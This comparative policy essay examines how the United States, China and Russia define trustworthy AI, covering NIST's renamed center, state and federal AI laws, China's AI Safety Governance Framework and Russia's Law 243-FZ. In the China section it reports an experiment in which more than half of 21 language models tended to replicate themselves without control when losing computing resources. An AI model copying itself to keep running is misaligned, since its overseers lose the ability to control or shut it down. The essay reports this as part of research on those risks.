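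The new mandate put security and competitiveness first. The center was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to compare American systems with adversaries' systems, including Chinese models. It was also to oppose foreign regulation of American technology that the administration considers burdensome. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes the center as industry's main contact in the government. The center tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

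The testing changed less than the name did, because the old institute had already tested models for national security risks. The larger loss was elsewhere in the remit, since individual rights had been one of the institute's concerns but have no comparable place in the center's mandate.

CAISI has since been renamed again, to CAISSI, after Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's stated reason was that the old term implied that the tools merely copy human thinking. The legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still presents the center as industry's main contact for testing.

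The center's independence is in doubt. An Associated Press investigation in November 2026, carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), found that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report to it informally. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It still publishes guidance, though. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people could do without it.

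### Different rules for different refusals

Federal agencies, sector regulators and the states each apply their own rules, so the protections for an American disadvantaged by an AI system depend on who used it and for what.

In April 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a benefit. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their effects, keep a human in charge and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless it gets a waiver. These rules resemble the EU's requirements for high-risk AI, but they apply to the government's own use. A separate order, 14319, requires the language models that agencies buy to be politically neutral.

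If a bank's software turns down a loan, federal credit law requires the bank to give the applicant specific reasons, however complicated the algorithm is. The law dates from the 1970s and applies whether or not the bank used AI. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI devices before they go on sale, so a company often needs evidence of validity to sell a scanner that detects tumours.

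Federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, whatever tools they use. But no general federal law gives applicants rejected by hiring software the right to know that software ranked them, or why it ranked them as it did.

The states have filled some of these gaps, with different harms in mind:

- **California** concentrates on catastrophe. Its 2025 law makes large developers of the most advanced models publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.
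- **New York** passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.
- **Colorado** began with discrimination. Its 2024 act would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent it.

Colorado's act never took effect in that form. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and the state rewrote the law before any court ruled. The replacement, which the governor signed in May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". For about two years, the original act had made Colorado the state closest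 to the EU's approach to high-risk AI, at least on paper.

### The attempt to override state laws

Companies complain that fifty sets of state rules would be costly, and the administration agrees. The Constitution lets Congress override state law, a power known as preemption. A president can't do the same by executive order, so the White House has tried other methods.

Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority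 to preempt state law. As Broadband Breakfast observes, none of these measures is a statute, and by late November the states' laws still stood except where the states themselves had changed them.

A narrower proposal in Congress, drafted by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have overridden some state laws for three years. It would also have put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

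The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would not affect state rules for organisations that use AI, protections for children or laws that apply to everyone. California and New York would probably lose the most, because their laws deal with what developers disclose and report. A Colorado rule requiring employers to notify job applicants would be more likely to survive.

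The November 2026 elections have already affected the bill. Democrats take over the majority in January, and on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any rule more protective than the federal one. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline even if the federal law allowed two weeks. Somebody will have to decide harder cases, such as whether a state rule that requires faster reports but covers fewer kinds of incident counts as more protective.

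Some of the industry also wants federal rules. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the technology policy coalition Chamber of Progress hopes the new majority will pay more attention to consumer protection. Any bill will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A federal law that adds protections is therefore more likely than before the election, but both that and a law that removes the states' protections are far from certain.

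### Dropped or narrowed?

Critics who think the United States has given up on trustworthy AI can point to the revoked order, the removal of "safety" from the institute's name and the instruction to edit the framework. The word "trustworthy" also appears to have become rarer in American documents, based on keyword counts by Ramich and colleagues. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the order's launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

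But the government still checks AI for several things, including performance. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The government also checks for political neutrality, at least in the AI that agencies buy.

The administration has become more demanding about security. Under Order 14409, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of direction. The request suggests that Washington still cares whether AI is safe to rely on. The rest of the order is largely about defending government networks, protecting intellectual property and keeping America's lead, according to the Congressional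 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

"Narrowed" therefore describes White House policy better, but it doesn't describe the whole country. The budget office's rules still protect people who apply for federal benefits, credit law still protects borrowers, and California has more binding rules for advanced AI than it had during Biden's presidency.

The narrowing matters most to people whom AI systems judge. Testing hiring software for age bias directly benefits a 55-year-old job applicant. Testing whether a chatbot can help build a biological weapon protects that applicant no more than anyone else, and it provides no grounds for challenging a rejection.

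Who gets to see the evidence also matters. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. Officials may have good reasons to keep some tests secret, since publishing every question would help developers prepare for the tests and might help attackers. But unless the government publishes at least its criteria and results, the public will have little basis for trusting even a model that passes a demanding test.

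## What does China mean by trustworthy AI?

Chinese writing on trustworthy AI has an engineering strand and a political one. Engineers at state institutes describe a product that works reliably, protects data and gives reasons for its results, which is close to NIST's description. The Communist Party and the government want AI that stays under control, helps the economy grow and doesn't threaten the political order. Recent official documents combine the two, so one list of risks can include software bugs, biological weapons and threats to ideology.

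### The engineering strand

The main engineering text is CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the industry ministry, and JD Explore Academy is a research lab of the online retailer JD. Sheehan translates the paper's five characteristics of trustworthiness in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). In plain terms, they are:

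1. **Reliable and controllable:** the system keeps working properly, and people can direct it.
2. **Transparent and explainable:** people can find out how it reaches its results.
3. **Data protection:** it keeps personal and other sensitive data safe.
4. **Clear responsibility:** someone identifiable answers for what it does.
5. **Diverse and inclusive:** it serves different groups of people fairly.

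The white paper recommends specific techniques as well as principles, including federated learning and differential privacy. Suppose ten hospitals want to train a model to detect tumours, but none may share its patients' scans. With federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own scans and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal something about individual patients, so the hospitals might also use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The paper also recommends more legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

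Very little in the list of characteristics is specifically Chinese. Sheehan found that the list matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and was close to the OECD's principles. The paper reviews dozens of foreign initiatives, including White House orders, European rules and projects at IBM, which explains the similarity. CAICT had started a programme to evaluate companies' products a few months earlier, so it had a practical use for the definition.

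The first paragraph of the preface, though, quotes a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo to safeguard "the interests of the people and national security" and to keep AI secure, reliable and controllable. The engineers then present their techniques as a way to carry out that instruction.

### The political strand

In June 2019, two months after the EU's guidelines, an expert committee of China's science ministry published eight principles for AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) lists them in English as harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Agile governance means finding and fixing problems as the technology changes.

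Trustworthiness is a minor part of the principles, whose title calls for "responsible" AI. The fifth principle lists it last among the qualities that systems should gradually acquire, after auditability, supervisability and traceability. The Chinese committee made trustworthiness one part of secure and controllable AI, whereas the EU's experts made it the overall goal, with human oversight as one of its requirements.

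DigiChina's translation of the first principle refers to AI development "respecting human rights", but the Chinese original uses *quanyi* (权益), "rights and interests", a broad term that Chinese law also applies to consumers. The usual term for human rights in treaties is *renquan* (人权). A European reader might take the English phrase to mean rights that people hold against the state, which the Chinese wording doesn't clearly promise.

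The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 gave trustworthiness slightly more prominence. One of their six basic requirements is that AI be "controllable and trustworthy". The others concern human well-being, fairness, privacy, responsibility and ethical literacy. Neither document is binding.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, are binding. The internet regulator and six other agencies issued them for companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers and users must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, freedom and equality. They may not generate content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability.

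The same article of the measures also requires providers to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and make their services more transparent and their output more accurate. These duties resemble CAICT's engineering approach to trustworthy AI, but they can conflict with the article's political requirements. For example, an accurate chatbot answer that embarrasses a minister might satisfy the duty of accuracy and still break the rule on the country's image. The EU's AI Act permits such an answer.

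### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The two strands come together in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), came from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. For version 2.0, released in September 2025, the regulator guided the work and the national computer emergency response centre organised it, bringing in research institutes and companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei.

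Neither version is legally binding. The regulator calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee in its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. NIST's framework is also voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulations much faster. Four months after version 1.0, the committee had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force.

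Version 1.0 divides 26 risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and include models that nobody can explain, poisoned training data and backdoors. Application risks come from how people use the technology and include leaks of office secrets, cyberattacks, crime, "cognitive warfare" through fake news and, listed last, AI that seizes control from humans.

The framework then pairs groups of risks with countermeasures. To counter discrimination, developers should filter the training data and check the outputs for bias by characteristics such as ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health. The developer of the hiring software from the earlier sections would therefore look for much the same age gap in China as in the EU, and neither the Chinese nor the EU document sets a numerical limit. Some pairings are much weaker. For AI that escapes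 human control, the nearest countermeasure in version 1.0 is to equip systems in key sectors with emergency controls.

### What version 2.0 added

The preface to version 2.0 says that AI advanced "beyond expectation" within a year, with the arrival of reasoning models and small, powerful open-source models. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a new third class of "derivative" risks, which arise when many people and companies use AI at once. For example, demand for accountants may fall if a million chatbots help with accounting, even though one such chatbot is harmless. This class also includes pressure on electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on human-like AI.

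The new version also grades risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A chatbot that suggests recipes to a few hundred people would presumably rank near the bottom, while an autonomous system running a regional power grid would rank near the top. The EU's high-risk list depends mainly on where people use the system. Regulators in each sector still have to adapt the Chinese scheme, so a company can't yet determine its obligations from the grade.

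Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. A flaw in such a model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and criminals can retrain it for their own purposes. Version 2.0 offers little remedy beyond a recommendation to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread.

The most important addition for the meaning of "trustworthy" is a new governance principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. An appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", supports it. The appendix's first principle calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. The appendix also requires value alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match human values.

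The first of these 2025 principles demands more human control than CAICT's 2021 list. A system that performed very well, explained its outputs and leaked no data would do well on most of CAICT's characteristics even if nobody could overrule it, but it would fail the 2025 principle. "Value alignment" is less clear, because people disagree about values. The 2023 measures partly settle this for companies serving the Chinese public by naming the values they must uphold.

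### Development, security and the individual

Both frameworks follow from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls on countries to give equal weight to development and security. European and American officials also want both growth and safety, but in China, giving the two equal weight affects what counts as a risk.

If development is itself a security goal, anything that slows it can be a security problem. Version 1.0's list of AI's inherent risks includes the possibility that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. An American official, however, might defend a ban on chip exports as a way to make the world safer from AI. Neither NIST's seven characteristics nor the EU's seven requirements include this risk.

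The pairing also explains why the same document may both promote companies' use of AI and require them to restrain it. Rules issued in May 2026 on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, aim for 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The rules also ban addictive algorithms, require that users keep the final decision, and provide for mandatory standards and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare.

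Version 1.0 promises to safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests, and then the legitimate rights and interests of citizens and organisations. The EU's rules for the largest models also cover threats to public security, but China's list is broader. TC260 lists as an ethical risk that AI may change "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and so disturb the social order. The framework could therefore treat it as a harm if many people decided against having children after talking to chatbots, even if none of them had suffered an obvious injury.

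China's idea of trustworthy AI also includes respect for other countries' sovereignty. The Global Initiative says that companies offering AI in another country should obey that country's laws, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's internal affairs and social system. These principles might appeal both to a small country worried about foreign election propaganda and to a government that wants foreign chatbots to stop criticising it.

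Individuals in China have enforceable rights against companies. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made by automation alone. A job applicant rejected by hiring software in Shanghai therefore has a clearer claim than one in most American states. But the applicant has no comparable way to challenge the state's decisions about which answers a chatbot may give.

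### Towards an AI law

China still has no comprehensive AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write narrow rules for one technology or risk at a time. A recent example from the legal directory Chambers is a set of draft rules from December 2025 for AI that simulates a human personality and forms emotional ties with users.

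China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 (Xinhua, *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development*, 2025). Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing group Concordia AI, points out that the article is in a chapter on what the state does to promote cybersecurity and creates no new duties for developers.

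The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for a system to manage AI risks over the full life cycle, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). In the same month, the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, proposed to advance AI legislation and speed up a framework for preventing and controlling AI risks, as AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports. In May the cabinet put "comprehensive AI legislation" on its agenda for the year (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026)). Chambers had described recent work as moving away from a standalone law. The legislation might be a single AI law or several coordinated ones, and companies won't know what it requires of them until drafts appear.

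### Is the ethical language only a cover for control?

A sceptic could dismiss all this talk of ethics and human control as a respectable cover for censorship. The best evidence for that view is in the rules that companies actually have to obey. Sheehan and Singer judge that control of politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI regulations, with privacy, discrimination and jobs in a supporting role. The difference in legal force is easy to see:

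| Concern | Main Chinese text | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political content | Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes |
| Discrimination | Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes, in general terms |
| Unlabelled AI-generated content | Labelling rules and standards (2025) | Yes |
| AI agents acting without the user's approval | Agent rules (2026) | Partly, with mandatory standards for high-risk sectors |
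| Knowledge of weapons of mass destruction | Framework 2.0 (2025) | No |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | Framework 2.0 (2025) | No |
| Falling demand for labour | Framework 2.0 (2025) | No |

TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies, published a week after version 2.0, reflect similar priorities. AI Safety in China reports that they cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. They do not mention loss of control. One example of the most serious level of emergency is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

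The framework's engineering detail suggests that it is more than a cover for censorship. Much of it would be useless to a censor, including its advice on badly labelled training data, stolen model parameters and images designed to fool a vision system. CAICT also recommended caution about artificial general intelligence in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

The framework's intended audience is also evidence that it is not a cover story. Sheehan and Singer conclude that it mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The regulator clearly cares about foreign opinion too, since both versions have official English translations and version 1.0 presents itself as a contribution to global governance. But it released version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Ten days after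 the release, TC260 was already asking for volunteers to draft a formal standard on grading risks, which would be unnecessary if the framework were only publicity.

Chinese scientists are studying the dangers that the framework describes, including self-replication. AI Safety in China describes an experiment in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether 21 language models would copy themselves to handle a sudden surge of work or when they were losing computing resources. More than half showed a tendency to replicate without control. The experiment is evidence about scientists more than about officials, but the two groups overlap. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the same laboratory, explained version 2.0 on the regulator's website and called its emphasis on human control a "major leap", as Jiang reports.

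Some of the concern comes from the security establishment. Li Yan directs technology and cybersecurity studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank. AI Safety in China reports that Li, in an interview sharply critical of American AI strategy, still named loss of control over advanced, self-learning systems as a global danger, along with the risk that rival powers misjudge each other and end up in a confrontation they can't stop.

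Chinese AI companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. In July 2025 CAICT led the release of a framework of these commitments, which added the prevention of frontier risks to a version from December 2024.

The Party's wish for political control gives it a good reason to fear runaway AI, so the sceptic is also wrong to treat the two as rivals. Sheehan and Singer describe the Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The Party has spent decades making sure that no organisation in China can defy it, so it has its own reason to dislike the idea of a machine that can, without borrowing from Western ethics.

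China's idea of trustworthy AI covers more than political control, but political control takes priority. China has had binding rules on what a chatbot may say about politics since 2023, while its measures for keeping advanced models under control are mostly advisory. This is partly because regulators everywhere find it easier to test for a forbidden phrase than for a tendency to escape, and even the EU's duties for the riskiest models began only in August 2025. But it is also partly a choice, as Sheehan and Singer find that Beijing still gives development opportunities more weight than risks, in both rhetoric and practice. A much better test of Beijing's intentions would be how it treated a model that gave every approved answer about politics but failed a test for loss of control. Neither the 2023 measures nor the amended Cybersecurity Law explicitly requires the developer to keep such a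 model off the market.

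## What does Russia mean by trusted AI?

Russia has two official definitions of trusted AI. A national standard from 2020 bases trust on the confidence of users and regulators, while a presidential decree from 2024 requires the technology to exclude harm. In March 2026 the government proposed a register of trusted models. The law that parliament passed in July instead gives special status to models that Russian companies develop and control, and has no category for trusted models.

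### Two definitions

The standard GOST R 59276-2020 has been in force since March 2021. It defines trust in an AI system as the confidence of the consumer, and where necessary of regulators and other interested parties, that the system can do its tasks to the required quality. A trusted system is one that the consumer and, where necessary, the regulators trust. *От угроз к доверию* ("From Threats to Trust", Chechulin 2025) quotes this definition alongside the later one.

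The standard therefore defines an attitude, and it doesn't require the confidence to be justified, whereas the ISO definition of trustworthiness at least includes the word "verifiable". Read literally, the Russian definition would count the used car with worn brakes as trusted for as long as the buyer believed in it. That is very unlikely to be the intended meaning, since the standard also classifies the factors that affect trust and the ways to secure it at each stage of a system's life.

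Decree 124 of February 2024, which amended Russia's national AI strategy, defines trusted AI technologies as those that meet security standards and whose developers took account of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics. Their use must also rule out any possibility of harming people, violating their fundamental rights and freedoms, or damaging the interests of society and the state. CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) provides the strategy's original text in English.

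In the decree, trust became a set of properties, which brings the Russian term closer to "trustworthy". The standard focuses on consumers, who want a system that works, but the decree also protects people who never chose to use the system, along with society and the state.

However, the decree's definition no longer mentions quality. A service that recommends films its users don't enjoy could therefore meet it, because the service is harmless, but not meet the standard's definition. NIST's position is closer to the standard's, since it treats validity as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI.

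"Excluding" harm is a very demanding requirement. According to Chechulin's summary, the 2019 strategy called for preventing and minimising the risks of AI, which allows for some remaining risk. The EU's AI Act also does this by requiring an "acceptable" level of risk. Suppose a scanner misses 2 tumours in every 100 and radiologists miss 5. A hospital that switched to the scanner would probably save lives, but it could not exclude harm to the patients whose tumours the scanner missed. Read literally, the decree would deny trusted status to the scanner and to almost any other AI system that matters. Damage to "the interests of society and the state" is even harder to exclude, because nobody can list those interests in advance.

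Officials can't apply the definition literally, so it probably works as a statement of aims, and the security standards are the part that somebody can check. The decree also sets a target of 80% public trust in AI by 2030, which again concerns an attitude.

### Scoring trust from 0 to 6

Under the decree's definition, a technology either excludes harm or it doesn't. Andrey Chechulin, a computer security specialist at the Russian Academy of Sciences' research centre in St Petersburg, wanted a way to distinguish between an autopilot and a chatbot, so he proposed a state register that would give AI systems a trust score. His proposal has no legal force.

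The register would cover datasets, models and software for use in government systems and critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. Each component gets between 0 and 2 points on several criteria. For models, these are the owner's record, openness of the code, functional correctness, legal compliance, resistance to attack, and reliability. Datasets and software have five criteria each. A dataset's score is a weighted average:

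D = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + w₄C₄ + w₅C₅

Each C is the score on one criterion, and the weights w add up to 1, so D also lies between 0 and 2. The model score M and the software score S work the same way. The score for the whole system is:

T = 3 × (w_D × D + w_M × M + w_S × S)

The three weights again add up to 1, and D, M and S are the lowest scores among the system's datasets, models and programs, respectively. Chechulin's slides misprint these formulas. They give the third criterion the first one's weight, multiply the software score by 3 although its scale only goes up to 2, and use C instead of S in the last formula.

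Suppose a ministry wants to use the hiring software from the earlier sections. With invented scores and equal weights, the calculation might look like this:

| Component | Scores on its criteria | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's own personnel records | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| CVs bought from a data broker | 1, 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1.0 |
| The model that ranks applicants | 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
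| The surrounding software | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.8 |

The broker's CVs get 0 on the last criterion because nobody has audited them. They are the weaker of the two datasets, so D is 1.0. The total is 3 × (1.0 + 1.5 + 1.8) ÷ 3, or 4.3. On Chechulin's scale, a system that scores 4 can be used for tasks that are not critical, such as help with paperwork. A score of 5 allows credit scoring and biometric identification, and a 6 allows unrestricted use in autopilots or the control of critical infrastructure.

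Chechulin writes that a system's rating depends on its least trusted data, models and software, which suggests that one bad component should limit the total score. But the formula applies this rule only within each type of component and then averages across types, so good software can make up for unaudited CVs. If the weakest component set the whole score, the ministry's system would get 3 × 1.0 = 3, a level Chechulin reserves for controlled environments. NIST's remark about the weakest characteristics raises a similar difficulty.

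Ownership and certification strongly affect the score. If the ministry got the same model from an unknown seller, and only the developer had tested whether it works correctly, the scores for ownership and functional correctness would both drop from 2 to 0. M would fall to about 0.83 and the total from 4.3 to 3.6, although the model would still rank every applicant the same way. This is defensible, since a buyer who can't examine a model has to rely on other evidence. But five of the six model criteria depend at least partly on who owns the model, who tested it or what certificates it has. For resistance to attack, the top score requires only that a laboratory or certification body has checked the model, though Chechulin presumably means that the model also passed.

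The score in this scheme depends partly on the owner's record, but not on the owner's nationality. The criterion for a dataset's legal compliance names the EU's data protection regulation alongside the Russian one. Openness is also a criterion, so a company that keeps its code secret cannot score 6 unless openness is given zero weight.

Someone would still have to choose the weights. If data counted for 60% of the total and the model and software for 20% each, the ministry's system would score about 3.8 instead of 4.3, even though none of its components had changed.

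### The register that disappeared

The government chose a simpler test. On 18 March 2026 it published a draft law covering nearly everyone who develops, runs or uses AI in Russia, with three categories of model: sovereign, national and trusted. BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) ("The AI Law in Russia") lists three conditions for entering the register of trusted models:

- **Security:** the model meets the requirements of two security agencies, FSTEC and the FSB.
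- **Territory:** the model processes data only in Russia.
- **Quality:** the model meets standards for its sector, from a ministry, a state corporation or the central bank.

Government information systems and the most important state-owned critical infrastructure could use only models from this register. The government could extend the rule to other infrastructure (Maximenko and Polevaya, 2026, *Требования к программному обеспечению и моделям искусственного интеллекта*, "Requirements for Software and AI Models").

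This nearly combined the two earlier definitions. The quality condition corresponded to the standard, which focused on whether a system does its job, and the security condition corresponded to the decree. The register also replaced the impossible demand to exclude harm with requirements that a model could pass or fail. But BGP Litigation noted that quality standards would differ by sector, and that nobody had explained how a model used in both banks and hospitals would be shown to meet them.

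Whether a model counted as sovereign or national depended on its origin. Lawyers disagreed even about these categories. BGP Litigation found the same requirements for both, while Maximenko and Polevaya thought a national model could make limited use of foreign datasets.

Businesses objected that the law would raise costs, slow down new products and push development abroad. They objected most strongly to the criteria for sovereign and national models, which required models to be developed in Russia by Russian citizens and companies, using Russian data. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, companies pointed out that no existing Russian model met all the sovereignty criteria, because every one used foreign components and open datasets. A presidential council on civil law also had objections, including that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code.

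By May the government had removed the limits on training data but kept the trusted category. *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (Soluyanov, 2026) reports that even foreign systems could qualify for it if they met the security requirements. The June text cut the draft from 21 articles to 13 and narrowed it to large foundation models. It dropped the trusted category, which depended mainly on checks, but kept a looser form of the criteria that had attracted the most objections.

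The bill reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). The Duma passed it on 8 July, and it became Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July.

Trusted models may yet return. *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) ("The Law on Supporting the Development of AI Technologies"), from the law firm Firm.One, noted in July that work continued on other AI laws and cited the March draft as an example. In the rules for ordinary software, "trusted" already means both checked and Russian. Since March 2026, Russia has had a register of trusted programs, which get the highest priority in purchases for the most important critical infrastructure. Maximenko and Polevaya explain that the programs' owners must be able to build them in isolation inside Russia, fix published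 vulnerabilities within 30 days and pass an examination at an accredited centre. The owners also may not pay foreigners for rights or development work.

### What Law 243-FZ requires

The law applies to models with at least a billion parameters that serve as a basis for other software and can do many different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. A small model built only to rank job applicants would fall outside the law.

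Developers don't have to seek a status. Those who do must meet these criteria, which Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets side by side:

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A Russian company controls every stage | A Russian company sets and changes the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open-source licence |
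| Reproducibility | The developer can repeat the whole process, including training | Not required |
| Data | In Russia, in data centres that Russian companies own | The same |
| Content | Complies with Russian law and "traditional values" | The same |

A company counts as Russian if the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without a second nationality controls more than half of the votes. A foreign investor could therefore hold 49%, which Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as an opening for joint ventures. A company would not qualify if the 51% holder were a Russian founder with a second nationality.

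None of these criteria concerns how well a model performs. A sovereign model could be worse than a foreign rival at spotting tumours and still keep its status. The law also requires developers of sovereign and national models to take security measures, set rules for the models' use, and keep documents for assessing their safety. Denuo points out that the law doesn't specify the security measures, and sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) adds that the authorities have yet to introduce penalties.

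The criteria are still relevant to trust, because a developer who can repeat the entire training process knows what went into the model, which makes hidden tampering easier to find. A foreign supplier also can't cut the country off from a model that a Russian company can rebuild. A power station operator, for example, has good reason to care whether its model will still be available next year, as well as whether it works today. According to Firm.One's summary, the explanatory note to the law lists technological independence alongside the security of the individual, society and the state.

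Individuals get much less from the law. The March draft would have let people demand an explanation and a human review of an AI decision that affected their rights. The summaries of the final law by Pepeliaev Group and sl.legal mention neither right. Russia's older personal data law prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they affect someone's rights or legitimate interests, unless the person consents in writing. If software automatically rejected a job applicant, the applicant would probably do better to rely on that older law.

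### Where Russian models may become compulsory

The new status brings state support and the right to train on lawfully accessible copyrighted works without asking the owners. The government can also reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models. The law takes effect in stages:

- **1 September 2026:** the general provisions came into force.
- **1 March 2027:** the rules on sovereign and national models begin, along with the government's power to make their use compulsory.
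- **1 September 2032:** the transition period ends.

Suppose a hospital in Kazan is running a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers on 1 March 2027, and the government later requires Russian models in healthcare. The hospital can keep its system until September 2032 if the data stays in Russia. A hospital that first installs such a model in April 2027 would not be exempt.

The list of fields where sovereign models would be compulsory has grown during the discussions. In August 2026, Vedomosti's *В РФ определили первые отрасли для приоритетного внедрения суверенных ИИ-моделей* named education and public services as the first priorities. Prime's *Правительство определит сферы применения суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026) reports that in October the prime minister spoke of allowing only sovereign models in critical infrastructure. By late November, the proposal covered education, healthcare,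 public administration and critical information infrastructure.

The government hasn't decided how strict the rule should be. According to SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026) ("Compulsory Russian AI"), some participants in the discussions want to allow only sovereign models, while others want to let organisations install and retrain open ones. Large companies point out that free open models are sometimes better than Russian ones. Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, proposes requiring sovereign or national models in the four fields, with exceptions. An organisation that uses a sovereign model could also run an open foreign model and compare the results.

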